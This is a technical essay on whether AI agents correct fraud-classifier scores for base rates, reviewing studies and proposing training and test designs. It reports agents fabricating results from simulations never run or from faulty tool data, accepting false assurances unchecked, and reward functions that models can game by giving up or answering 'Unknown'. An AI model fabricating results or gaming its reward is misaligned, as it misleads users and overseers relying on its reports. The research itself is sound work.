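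For example, suppose the true probability of fraud is 15.5%, so blocking the message has an average loss 4.5 higher than delivering it. If a model estimates 30% and blocks the message, the extra loss of 4.5 comes from its estimate. If it estimates 15.5% and still blocks the message, the same loss comes from failing to act on its estimate. If it estimates 30% but delivers the message, the estimate contributes 4.5 and the failure to act on it contributes −4.5, so the errors cancel.

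Each prompt contained a table of labelled cases with up to five yes/no features, and the model estimated the probability for a new case. In a separate prompt, it chose an action for given costs. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly errors, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. With five features, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had losses, mainly because their probability estimates were inaccurate.

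Some of those beliefs may have been reasonable. The researchers made the probability depend only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't state this. The losses fell when the researchers instead scored the models against the frequency among cases with exactly the same features.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on its own estimates, even in the simplest tasks. Even when given the probability directly, it chose the wrong action in 10% to 13% of cases. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the right one.

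### What reasoning and code change

The clearest test of how models update on stated probabilities is *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026). A model had to identify fictional proteins from the results of fictional experiments, so it couldn't rely on remembered answers. The prompt listed eight possible classes, the prior probability of each, and the distributions needed to work out how likely each result was for each class.

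The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities q were from the correct ones p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The sum covers all possible classes, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the correct probability of fraud were 15.5% and a model output 90%, the divergence would be 1.53. The divergence is especially large when a model assigns a probability near zero to a class that is likely.

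When Qwen2.5 32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6 35B answered without reasoning, they all departed far from Bayes' rule, and their final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. The two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6 could also reason before answering, and when they did, their probabilities were almost exactly right. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent at choosing experiments and identifying the protein.

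In a harder version, no simple formula gave the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. An agent should therefore use code for any calculation beyond simple arithmetic.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, someone can sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10, and together the bets will pay back exactly 1. When asked about related events in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B gave inconsistent probabilities in more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. When asked in a single conversation, Gemini did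 so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. An agent that estimates related probabilities in separate calls should therefore include its earlier answers in each new call.

### Calculating with a base rate and noticing its absence

To use a base rate correctly, an agent has to be able to calculate with a stated figure and to notice when the figure it needs is missing or already included in the score. In the mail room, the ability to calculate is enough only if the prompt also gives the vendor's reference base rate.

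| Study | How the base rate appears | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, engineers and lawyers | Stated | Calculating |
| Cab and mammography problems with percentages | Stated | Calculating |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, natural frequencies | Already included in the counts | Calculating, since the question points to the right counts |
| von Felten and colleagues | Described in words; the classifier's training mix is hidden | Partly noticing |
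| Gupta and colleagues | Stated, or shown through examples | Using a given rate |
| Vitali and Banaji | Supplied by the model on request | Calculating, but weakly |
| Sun, Wang and colleagues | Already included in the labelled cases | Calculating and acting on the result |
| Filbry and colleagues | Stated | Calculating |

In every language-model test in the table, the model received a base rate, received cases from which it could calculate one, or was asked for one. Modern reasoning models should therefore be able to correct the mail room's score when the prompt states both base rates, which is much simpler than identifying the proteins. We can't tell from these results whether the models would ask for a missing reference base rate, or would leave a score alone if the company had already recalibrated it.

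Bar-Hillel describes a more direct test of whether people notice base rates. In 1973, Hammerton gave people a problem much like the cab problem but left out the base rate, and they showed no sign of realising they needed it.

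## How much agents trust what their tools report

An agent that can account for base rates still has to decide how much to trust the classifier's score. It will repeat the classifier's mistakes if it defers too much and waste good evidence if it defers too little.

Most experiments on how much agents trust their tools have used categorical claims, such as "this check is missing", or wrong data from a faulty tool. There is less evidence about probabilities, and it comes mainly from studies of forecasting models that saw market prices and agents that received a confidence score with each tool result.

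### True and false notes about code

Programmers use static analysers, which examine code without running it, to find security flaws. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models use an analyser's notes when they audit functions written in C or C++. They used 916 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and collected 16,572 audits from eleven model configurations. The function stayed the same while the notes varied across six conditions:

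- no notes
- all of the analyser's notes, which were true
- only the true notes about the operations that the repair affected
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance that a missing check was present
- a false alarm that an existing check was missing

An auditor could refute the false notes by reading the function. For example, one note cited line 12 as a check for a negative number, but line 12 only returned an error code.

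Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances hurt more than true notes helped. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, and 64% when given false assurances about them. Four of the seven models tested later lost 13 to 19 points.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when given a false alarm, compared with 67% when given true notes. The alarm apparently led it to look for the check, which it then found.

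Accuracy can hide deference, because a false alarm can't do much to a model that already flags nearly every function. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

assurance shift = P("safe" | false assurance) − P("safe" | true notes)

alarm shift = P("vulnerable" | false alarm) − P("vulnerable" | true notes)

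asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For the seven later models, the assurance shift averaged 0.11 and the alarm shift averaged −0.06, so false alarms slightly backfired. The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction of a positive asymmetry before running these models, but no third party recorded the date.

The models seem to have trusted assurances mainly because they didn't check them. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When a separate prompt told it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. Part of the gap may exist because assurances are harder to refute, since the model has to establish that a check is absent. The model was also too sceptical of alarms in general, refuting 45% of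 the true ones.

### Low scores as assurances

A low fraud score, like an assurance, gives the agent a reason to stop looking. If agents treat scores the way these auditors treated notes, they will question a score of 0.90 and accept one of 0.02. This is an inference, since Liu and Gao tested only categorical claims.

In the earlier mail room example, a classifier calibrated at a 50% fraud rate gave 942 of 1,000 messages a score of 0.37, and 11 of those were frauds. That score should lower the probability of fraud only from 2% to 1.2%, so it is a poor reason to ignore a suspicious change of bank details. If low scores reduced the agent's own detection rate by 11 percentage points, as false assurances did for deepseek-chat, the agent would miss about one more fraud per 1,000 messages.

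A score is also harder to check than a note about code, which cites a line that the auditor can read. The score comes without reasons, so the agent can only look for its own evidence, for example in the supplier's payment history.

### Wrong data that looks right

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested what agents do when a tool returns wrong data with no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks with tools such as file systems, trading platforms and travel booking. In each faulty trial, one tool call either failed with an explicit error or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

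Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% probably weren't real detections. A language model classified these reactions from what the agents wrote, so it would have missed an agent that noticed the fault without mentioning it.

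In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) compared agents' final answers with the truth. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with nine kinds of tool fault, giving 2,100 faulty runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of these runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750.

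Incomplete data led agents to fabricate answers most often, in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs but usually admitted that they had no answer. To isolate the effect of a fault's content, Kaynar and colleagues inserted different responses at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when given misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when told that the data was unavailable.

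Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, changed what a data-analysis tool returned but left the source tables intact, so an agent could in principle always find the correct answer. For example, a tool might return the highest revenue correctly but attach it to the wrong store. Across 118 tasks, such changes lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework that ran the agent.

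None of the three studies gave agents a probability to interpret. But a miscalibrated fraud score resembles the quiet faults, because 0.90 is a normal value for a classifier to return and nothing in the response indicates that it is wrong for this mail room.

### Which checks help

Telling the agent to be careful helped little in these experiments. Checks outside the agent's main task worked better, though they also had gaps.

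| Remedy | What changed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to check every tool result | Wrong values noticed: 60.6% → 59.6% | Kraishan |
| A prompt never to invent values | Fabricated answers from partial data: 38% → 40% | Kaynar and colleagues |
| A prompt that presents assurances as claims to verify | Vulnerable functions found despite false assurances: 38% → 45%, possibly chance | Liu and Gao |
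| A separate call that checks each claim | The same measure: 54% → 66% for deepseek-chat; 78% → 84% for qwen-plus, possibly chance | Liu and Gao |
| A second model and code that monitor the agent | Fabricated answers from partial data: 38.3% → 32.1% | Kaynar and colleagues |
| A second attempt after a one-time fault | Tasks solved: 89% → 100% | Tao and Yin |

The third row shows that a prompt's gains in a first test may not carry over to new cases. This prompt raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions that Liu and Gao used to choose among four ways of presenting the notes, but most of the gain disappeared on new functions. The separate call held up better, at least for deepseek-chat. In an earlier comparison, the separate call worked better when the auditor saw a list of the refuted claims than when the researchers removed them.

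The monitor used by Kaynar and colleagues helped more with other faults, and reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall. Its code looks for values that appear in no tool output and recalculates totals, so it can't catch a total that correctly adds up an incomplete set of rows.

In Tao and Yin's test, the second attempt succeeded without any instruction to verify. The fault occurred only once, so the agent could get correct data by trying again. When faults could recur, agents still adopted the wrong answer after checking in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data. In a smaller test with public tables, agents that started again with clean data were right all 48 times, while those that again received fully corrupted data were right in none of 48.

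Miscalibration is a recurring fault, so calling the same fraud classifier again is unlikely to correct it.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps agents notice bad data is mixed. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents had to act without writing out their reasoning. But in Kraishan's test, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families. The results don't directly conflict, because Kraishan's prompt told the non-reasoning models to work step by step too. Some written reasoning may help an agent notice bad data, even if more reasoning doesn't help further.

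### Stated trust and actual bets

Agents can also trust a tool too little. In Chu and Huang's benchmark, six of the seven models paid for needless tests of a partner. People often trust algorithms less than human experts even when the algorithms do better, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, looked for the same bias in language models and found that the result depended on how they asked.

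In mid-2024, researchers asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks. On average, every model rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each source and asked them to bet $100 on which source would get the next one right. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the researchers varied whether the human or the algorithm was the more accurate one.

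Most models now favoured the algorithm. Bo and colleagues estimate that the smaller models bet on it 68% of the time even when the human had the better record. Larger models made this mistake much less often. Ten predictions are limited evidence, so a strong prior belief in algorithms could justify some of these bets, but the same models had just rated algorithms as less trustworthy.

Newer models behaved differently when the researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026. Versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 mostly bet on the source with the better record. Their average trust ratings were nearly neutral, though they rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The gap between their ratings and bets was smaller than before and slightly in the opposite direction.

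A company therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's account of how much it trusts a classifier. A tool's description may also affect how much an agent trusts it. The 2024 models gave higher trust ratings to an "expert algorithm" than to an "algorithm", and lower ratings to an "LLM agent", without information about how well each performed. These experiments used trust ratings and yes/no predictions, so they don't show how a model would weigh a score of 0.90 from each source.

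### Forecasting models and market prices

Prediction markets offer a test with real probabilities. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.80 implies a probability of about 80%. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave language models news reports and recent prices from the market Kalshi, then asked the models for their own probabilities.

The models' probabilities generally followed market prices but were less extreme, especially when the price was close to $1. At those prices, Llama 4 Scout's probabilities were particularly low, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. The models seem to have relied heavily on prices, since they forecast almost as well with prices alone as with prices and news.

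The models may have been justified in some of their caution in staying below the market price. Yang and colleagues made this comparison only for events that happened, where a higher probability always looks better. If 100 contracts cost $0.95 each and 90 pay out, a forecast of 0.90 is better for the whole group, even though 0.95 looks better for each of the 90. In the full benchmark of 1,367 events, the market's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.069, higher than the 0.041 to 0.067 for the five models the researchers highlighted.

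The timing of the forecasts gives stronger evidence that the models deferred too little to the market. Some models beat the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market did better in the last hours before an outcome. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the market's faster response to news. But the models could see recent prices, and one that copied them would have done about as well as the market. By Dorst and colleagues' standard of expected accuracy, the models should have deferred more as the outcome approached. Web search can cause the opposite problem by making agents overconfident, as the next section explains.

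### A score with every tool result

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents use the value of a score. As an agent worked on a task, a smaller open model scored each proposed action from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be correct. The score came from the probabilities that the smaller model assigned to the words of the action and to "yes" when asked whether the action was correct. The agent saw the score alongside the action's result before deciding what to do next.

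The researchers compared this with several alternatives, including a random number in place of the score. They used 193 tasks that required shell commands and, for the main comparisons, 417 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that the agent controls with Python code.

| What the agent saw with each result | Shell tasks solved | AppWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 39.9% | 59.5% |
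| A notice that its work was under review, but no number | 38.9% | Not tested |
| A random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| A score based only on the probability of "yes" | 43.0% | Not tested |
| The full score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

The agent solved 7.8 percentage points more of the shell tasks with the full score than with a random number, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The agent therefore got more from the score than a reminder to be careful. The score based only on "yes", which is similar to how many guard models produce theirs, did no better than a random number.

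In AppWorld, a random number helped the agent as much as the full score, so a company that compared the score only with no number at all would have wrongly concluded that the score's content was useful. This result doesn't show that the agent ignored the score's value, because the score predicted task success no better than chance. Python errors in AppWorld also usually produce a message, so the agent already knew about many of its mistakes, whereas in sample runs of the shell tasks, half of the wrong steps gave normal-looking output with no error message.

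The full score averaged 0.64 on the shell tasks and varied little, whereas the random numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sometimes fell below 0.10. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from very low random numbers that led the agent to abandon correct work.

A separate experiment by Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem. Two agents wrote calls to software functions, then saw scores for those calls and could make corrections. In the control condition, the agents saw the same scores attached to the wrong calls. Both agents did better with the correctly matched scores, so they were using information about which calls were doubtful. On two other benchmarks, where the agents could check their calls against real results or recalculate the answer, reviewing with the scores worked no better than reviewing without them.

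An agent could get these benefits by treating the scores as a ranking and rechecking the lowest ones. The experiments don't show that it would read a score of 0.60 as a 60% chance of being correct, or that it would adjust the score for a different base rate.

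## Training agents to weigh scores

Telling agents to be careful did little to help them handle bad tool results, so developers may have to train them to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and shifts towards those that earn more reward. If only correct answers earn a reward, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no incentive to report uncertainty. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, creates that incentive by rewarding accurate confidence estimates.

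### Rewarding the true probability

Suppose the message about the supplier's bank details has a 15.5% chance of being fraudulent, and the agent pays a Brier penalty on its stated probability. The expected penalties are:

- for reporting 0.90: 0.155 × 0.10² + 0.845 × 0.90² = 0.686
- for reporting 0.155: 0.155 × 0.845² + 0.845 × 0.155² = 0.131

An agent that ignored the classifier and reported 0.02 would pay 0.149. Nobody can get below 0.131, because the outcome is uncertain.

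Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this idea to train models that answer a question and state their confidence q in the answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

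The last term disappears when q = p, and p² rises with p. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true probability. In the mail room, answering "honest" with a confidence of 0.845 gets an average reward of 0.714, while answering "fraudulent" with a confidence of 0.155 gets 0.024.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. On new HotpotQA questions, the model's ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Their accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

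The gain only partly carried over to six other datasets, where the ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.40 before any training and 0.46 after training for correctness alone. An average calibration error of 21 percentage points is still too large for an agent that compares probabilities with a decision threshold.

### Rewards that models can game

RLCR needs its correctness term because a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could avoid any penalty by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. That answer is certain to be wrong, so zero confidence is accurate and the penalty is zero.

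*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a safe reward. The expected reward must be highest when the agent reports its true probability of being right, and it must never fall as that probability rises. A reward that meets the first condition also meets the second if a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence.

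If the Brier penalty has a weight of k, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so weights up to 1 are safe. With a weight of 2, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up and submitting a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a similar version of HotpotQA. The table shows its accuracy.

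| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The same penalty did almost no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a developer could easily miss the fault in a small test.

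Some safe rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In theory, models trained on any of them learn to report the true probability, but the trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalised less.

An agent that only estimates the probability of fraud can't use this loophole, because it doesn't decide whether a message is fraudulent. The plain Brier penalty is enough for such an agent if it must give an estimate for every message.

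### Search raises confidence and running code lowers it

In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues reported that a tool's effect on an agent's confidence depends on the kind of tool. They compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, prompted to use a tool, and trained to use it. The table shows the average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

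| Tool and test | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, while faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but they tested search only on factual questions and code only on maths, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. They didn't test classifiers, which, like search, give no sign of an error.

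Training search agents with RLCR's reward to reduce their overconfidence cut the 3B agent's expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The reward is safe in theory, but it gives agents little incentive to improve on hard questions. A calibrated agent with probability p of answering correctly has an expected reward of p², which is almost flat near zero. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 when only correctness counts.

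Their alternative keeps a gap between right and wrong answers at every level of confidence:

reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂q²

The reward is at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. However, a model earns the most on average by reporting its true probability of being right only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a 15.5% chance of being right would earn the most on average by reporting 27%.

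With this reward, the 3B agent kept its accuracy, at 45.5%, but its ECE of 0.303 was still far worse than under RLCR. On a set of unfamiliar factual questions, its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The agents trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but they were still better calibrated than ordinary search agents when Xuan and colleagues switched them to live web search. The researchers also used the reward to train an agent that solves maths problems with code. Its ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024.

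### Copying an ideal Bayesian

A developer can also train a model on examples of good reasoning under uncertainty. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which, each round, an assistant recommends one of three new flights and then sees which one the user wanted. After five rounds, an ideal Bayesian assistant, which keeps a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences, picked the right flight 81% of the time.

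Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the flights users wanted and another on the ideal assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. Accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 61% with the correct answers and to 76% with the ideal assistant's guesses. Training on the guesses probably works better because they reflect what the evidence supports at each stage, whereas the correct answer depends on preferences that the model can't yet know. Similarly, an agent trained on fraud labels learns that one message scored 0.90 was honest, but not that the right estimate was 15.5%.

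The skill carried over to related tasks. The model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses recommended the right hotel 66% of the time, compared with 53% for the model trained on correct answers. For real products, the figures were 73% and 61%.

In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internal layers of the same models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. The Bayes-trained Gemma matched the ideal assistant's choice 84% of the time, and the answer-trained one did so 69% of the time. The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, but more accurately from the Bayes-trained one.

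The researchers then altered those internal estimates to see whether the recommendations changed as Bayes' rule would require. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 on this test. The answer-trained model scored 0.52, close to chance, so it seems to have made little use of the estimates it had encoded.

Finally, they fed each model's internal estimates into an explicit calculation of the best flight. Agreement with the ideal assistant rose from 84% to 86% for the Bayes-trained model and from 69% to 78% for the answer-trained one. An outside calculation can therefore correct some of a model's reasoning errors, but it can't correct poor estimates supplied by the model.

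A different experiment found much less transfer. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy a Bayesian program that asks the question expected to be most informative and updates its beliefs after each answer. The model's success rate at working out hidden logic circuits rose from 0% to 93%, and it needed 3.4 guesses instead of 32 to find a secret word. Writing out the program's beliefs helped most when the final decision required a further calculation. But the model showed little of this skill on a type of task left out of its training. Flights, hotels and products all involve inferring preferences from choices, while circuits and secret words have much less in common. An agent trained only on fraud scores might likewise fail with relevance scores.

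### Training beliefs and decisions together

Sun and colleagues, who separated losses caused by wrong beliefs from those caused by wrong actions, also tested whether training a model to improve its beliefs would improve its actions, and vice versa. They trained Qwen3-8B on tables of cases, weather descriptions and simulated clinical notes, for which they could calculate the true probability. They rewarded the model for estimating that probability closely, for choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, or for both.

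Training on beliefs alone made the probabilities more accurate but improved decisions much less, unless the model had its own estimate in its context when it made the decision. Training on decisions alone improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. Training on an even mix of the two improved both, whether the researchers asked for the probability and the decision together or separately. Decisions also improved at cost thresholds not used in training, and when the researchers added an option to defer.

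### Learning reliability from a record

An agent that uses the same classifier repeatedly could judge it by its record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler version of this, with other models in place of the classifier. The agent received five earlier questions with two models' answers, then a new question with both models' answers and reasoning. One model had always been right and the other always wrong.

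Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach Qwen2.5-3B to use the record. Swapping the peers' roles on the final question would have made a model that relied on the record do far worse, but Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy only fell from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task. The model first saw only the record, wrote a profile of each peer, and was rewarded for naming the reliable one. It then answered the new question using the profile instead of the record. Accuracy rose to 100% on both tests. When the researchers gave the same reward in a single step, accuracy on maths fell to 75.7%, because the model could identify the reliable peer from the current answers without using the record.

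Trust built this way leads to errors when a reliable source fails. Gemini 3 Flash used the two-step method without extra training, and its accuracy fell by more than 40% when the peers swapped roles. Changing a classifier's version would pose the same danger. A classifier is also harder to judge than these peers, because its evidence varies in strength and it is rarely right every time or wrong every time.

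### A proposed training environment

None of these studies trained agents on scores from classifiers with different reference populations. The environment described here is a proposal for doing that with simulated classifiers, whose correct probabilities a program can calculate. Each episode would have five steps:

1. The simulator draws a base rate for the stream, for example between 0.1% and 50%. It separately draws a classifier with its own reference base rate, slope and ability to separate the classes.
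2. It draws fraudulent and honest messages at the stream's base rate and gives each one a score from that classifier.
3. The agent sees a score and the classifier's documentation, which may be correct, missing or wrong.
4. The agent states a probability or chooses an action at given costs.
5. Occasionally, the simulator reveals whether the message was fraudulent before it sends the next one.

If the agent knows everything about the classifier, the correct answer is

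log-odds of fraud = log-odds of the base rate + slope × (log-odds of the score − log-odds of the reference base rate)

With a slope of 1, this is the base-rate correction described earlier.

When the documentation is missing, the target should be the average over all the classifiers that fit what the agent has seen. In the earlier example with two equally likely reference base rates, this was about 26%. The simulator can calculate this average because it draws each kind of classifier at a known rate.

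Rewarding closeness to this target is less noisy than rewarding agreement with the outcome. When the true probability is 15.5%, the message is honest 84.5% of the time, and in those cases an agent that reported 2% would get a better Brier score than one that correctly reported 15.5%. The environment should also reward decisions, as in Sun and colleagues' mixed training, because squared error hardly distinguishes 0.2% from 2%, and that difference matters if a missed fraud is very expensive.

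An agent trained with a fixed base rate would learn to discount every score by the same amount. Suppose every training stream had 2% fraud and every classifier had a reference base rate of 50%. The agent could earn the full reward by subtracting 3.89 from the log-odds of every score, without reading any documentation. It would then turn 0.90 into 15.5% even if the company had already recalibrated the scores and the right answer was 90%. The agent would learn other shortcuts if other features stayed fixed during training.

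| What the simulator should vary | What the agent could learn if it didn't |
|---|---|
| Base rate of the stream | To lower every score by the same amount |
| Reference base rate | To correct for the base rate even when the score already includes it |
| Slope | To take differences between scores at face value |
| Accuracy of the documentation | To copy the stated figures without checking them |
| Number of revealed outcomes | To ignore outcomes, or to depend on them |
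| Vendor names, wording and type of task | To trust certain names, or to use the skill only for fraud |

The agent would also expect real vendors to resemble the simulated ones, so if half the simulated vendors calibrated on balanced samples, it would expect half of real vendors to do the same. Real classifiers also have irregular faults, such as scores that depend on the names of the options. Developers should therefore include scores from real classifiers on labelled cases in the training data.

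### Aids that need no training

Some of the difficulty comes from missing information, which training can't supply. A vendor could return a short data sheet with each score. For the mail room's classifier, the sheet might show that the vendor tested 1,000 messages, that half were fraudulent, and that 225 of the 250 messages scored about 0.90 were fraudulent. It should also give the definition of fraud, the model version and the test date. An agent that knows its own base rate could then use these figures to correct the score, provided that fraudulent and honest messages each look the same in the mail room as they did in the vendor's test.

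A code tool can then do the arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues' tests showed how much code can help with harder probability problems. Qiu and colleagues found that in simple tasks, a program that worked from the model's stated beliefs usually made better recommendations than the model itself. But a program can't check whether the agent has entered the right reference base rate. It should require the agent to enter that rate, and return a range if the agent doesn't know it.

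Recalibrating scores outside the agent solves the problem for a stream with enough labels, because the agent can then use the scores directly. Damani and colleagues' comparison suggests that training the agent may add little in that case. They trained a separate model to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths. However, the separate model was as large as the one it was checking, whereas Platt scaling fits only two parameters.

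A company with one mailbox and a few hundred investigated frauds should therefore recalibrate the scores rather than train the agent. Training makes more sense for a developer whose agents will call many classifiers on unlabeled streams. The data sheet will often be missing or wrong, and those agents will have to decide whether to correct a score, leave it unchanged or ask for more information.

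## Testing whether an agent weighs scores correctly

The simulator proposed for training would also be useful for testing. The test outlined here is a proposal too, but it combines methods that psychologists, economists and AI researchers already use.

### Building the test items

For each item, the tester takes four steps:

1. Choose the base rate of the stream, the classifier's reference base rate and slope, and the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the message.
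2. Calculate the score this classifier would return and the correct probability of fraud.
3. Write a task that shows the agent the score, with documents that state, omit or misstate the other figures.
4. Ask for a probability in one conversation and for an action at given costs in another.

The score follows from rearranging the training environment's formula:

log-odds of the score = log-odds of the reference base rate + (log likelihood ratio) / slope

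With a reference base rate of 50%, a slope of 1 and a likelihood ratio of 9, the score is 0.90.

If the documents omit the reference base rate, the tester has to tell the agent how common each kind of vendor is, because otherwise no single answer is correct. If the documents misstate it, the agent needs some way to find out. Suppose the documents state that the vendor calibrated the scores on the company's own mail, but in a log, 58 of the last 1,000 messages scored 0.90. A classifier calibrated on that mail could give that score to at most about 22 of them, so a careful agent would reject the claim.

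### Matched pairs

A single item can't show whether an agent understands base rates, because a fixed habit may happen to give the right answer. The test therefore centers on a pair of items with the same message, the same score of 0.90 and the same 2% base rate. They differ only in the sentence describing how the vendor calibrated the scores. If the vendor used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest messages, the answer is 15.5%. If it used a random sample of this company's mail, the answer is 90%.

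An agent that copies every score fails the version whose correct answer is 15.5%, and one that discounts every score because fraud is rare fails the version whose correct answer is 90%. An agent should pass the pair only if both answers are close to the correct ones, for example within 0.5 in log-odds. That allows roughly 10% to 23% in the first version and 85% to 94% in the second. If the tester scored the versions separately, each of these agents would score 50%. Even with paired scoring, an agent that chose between the two answers at random would pass a quarter of the pairs.

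The tester can build similar pairs for the other quantities. The table starts from the 15.5% version each time and changes one thing.

| What changes | From | To | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference base rate | 50% | 2% | 15.5% → 90% |
| Base rate of the stream | 2% | 10% | 15.5% → 50% |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.99 | 15.5% → 67% |
| Slope | 1 | 0.5 | 15.5% → 5.8% |

### Pairs in which the answer should stay the same

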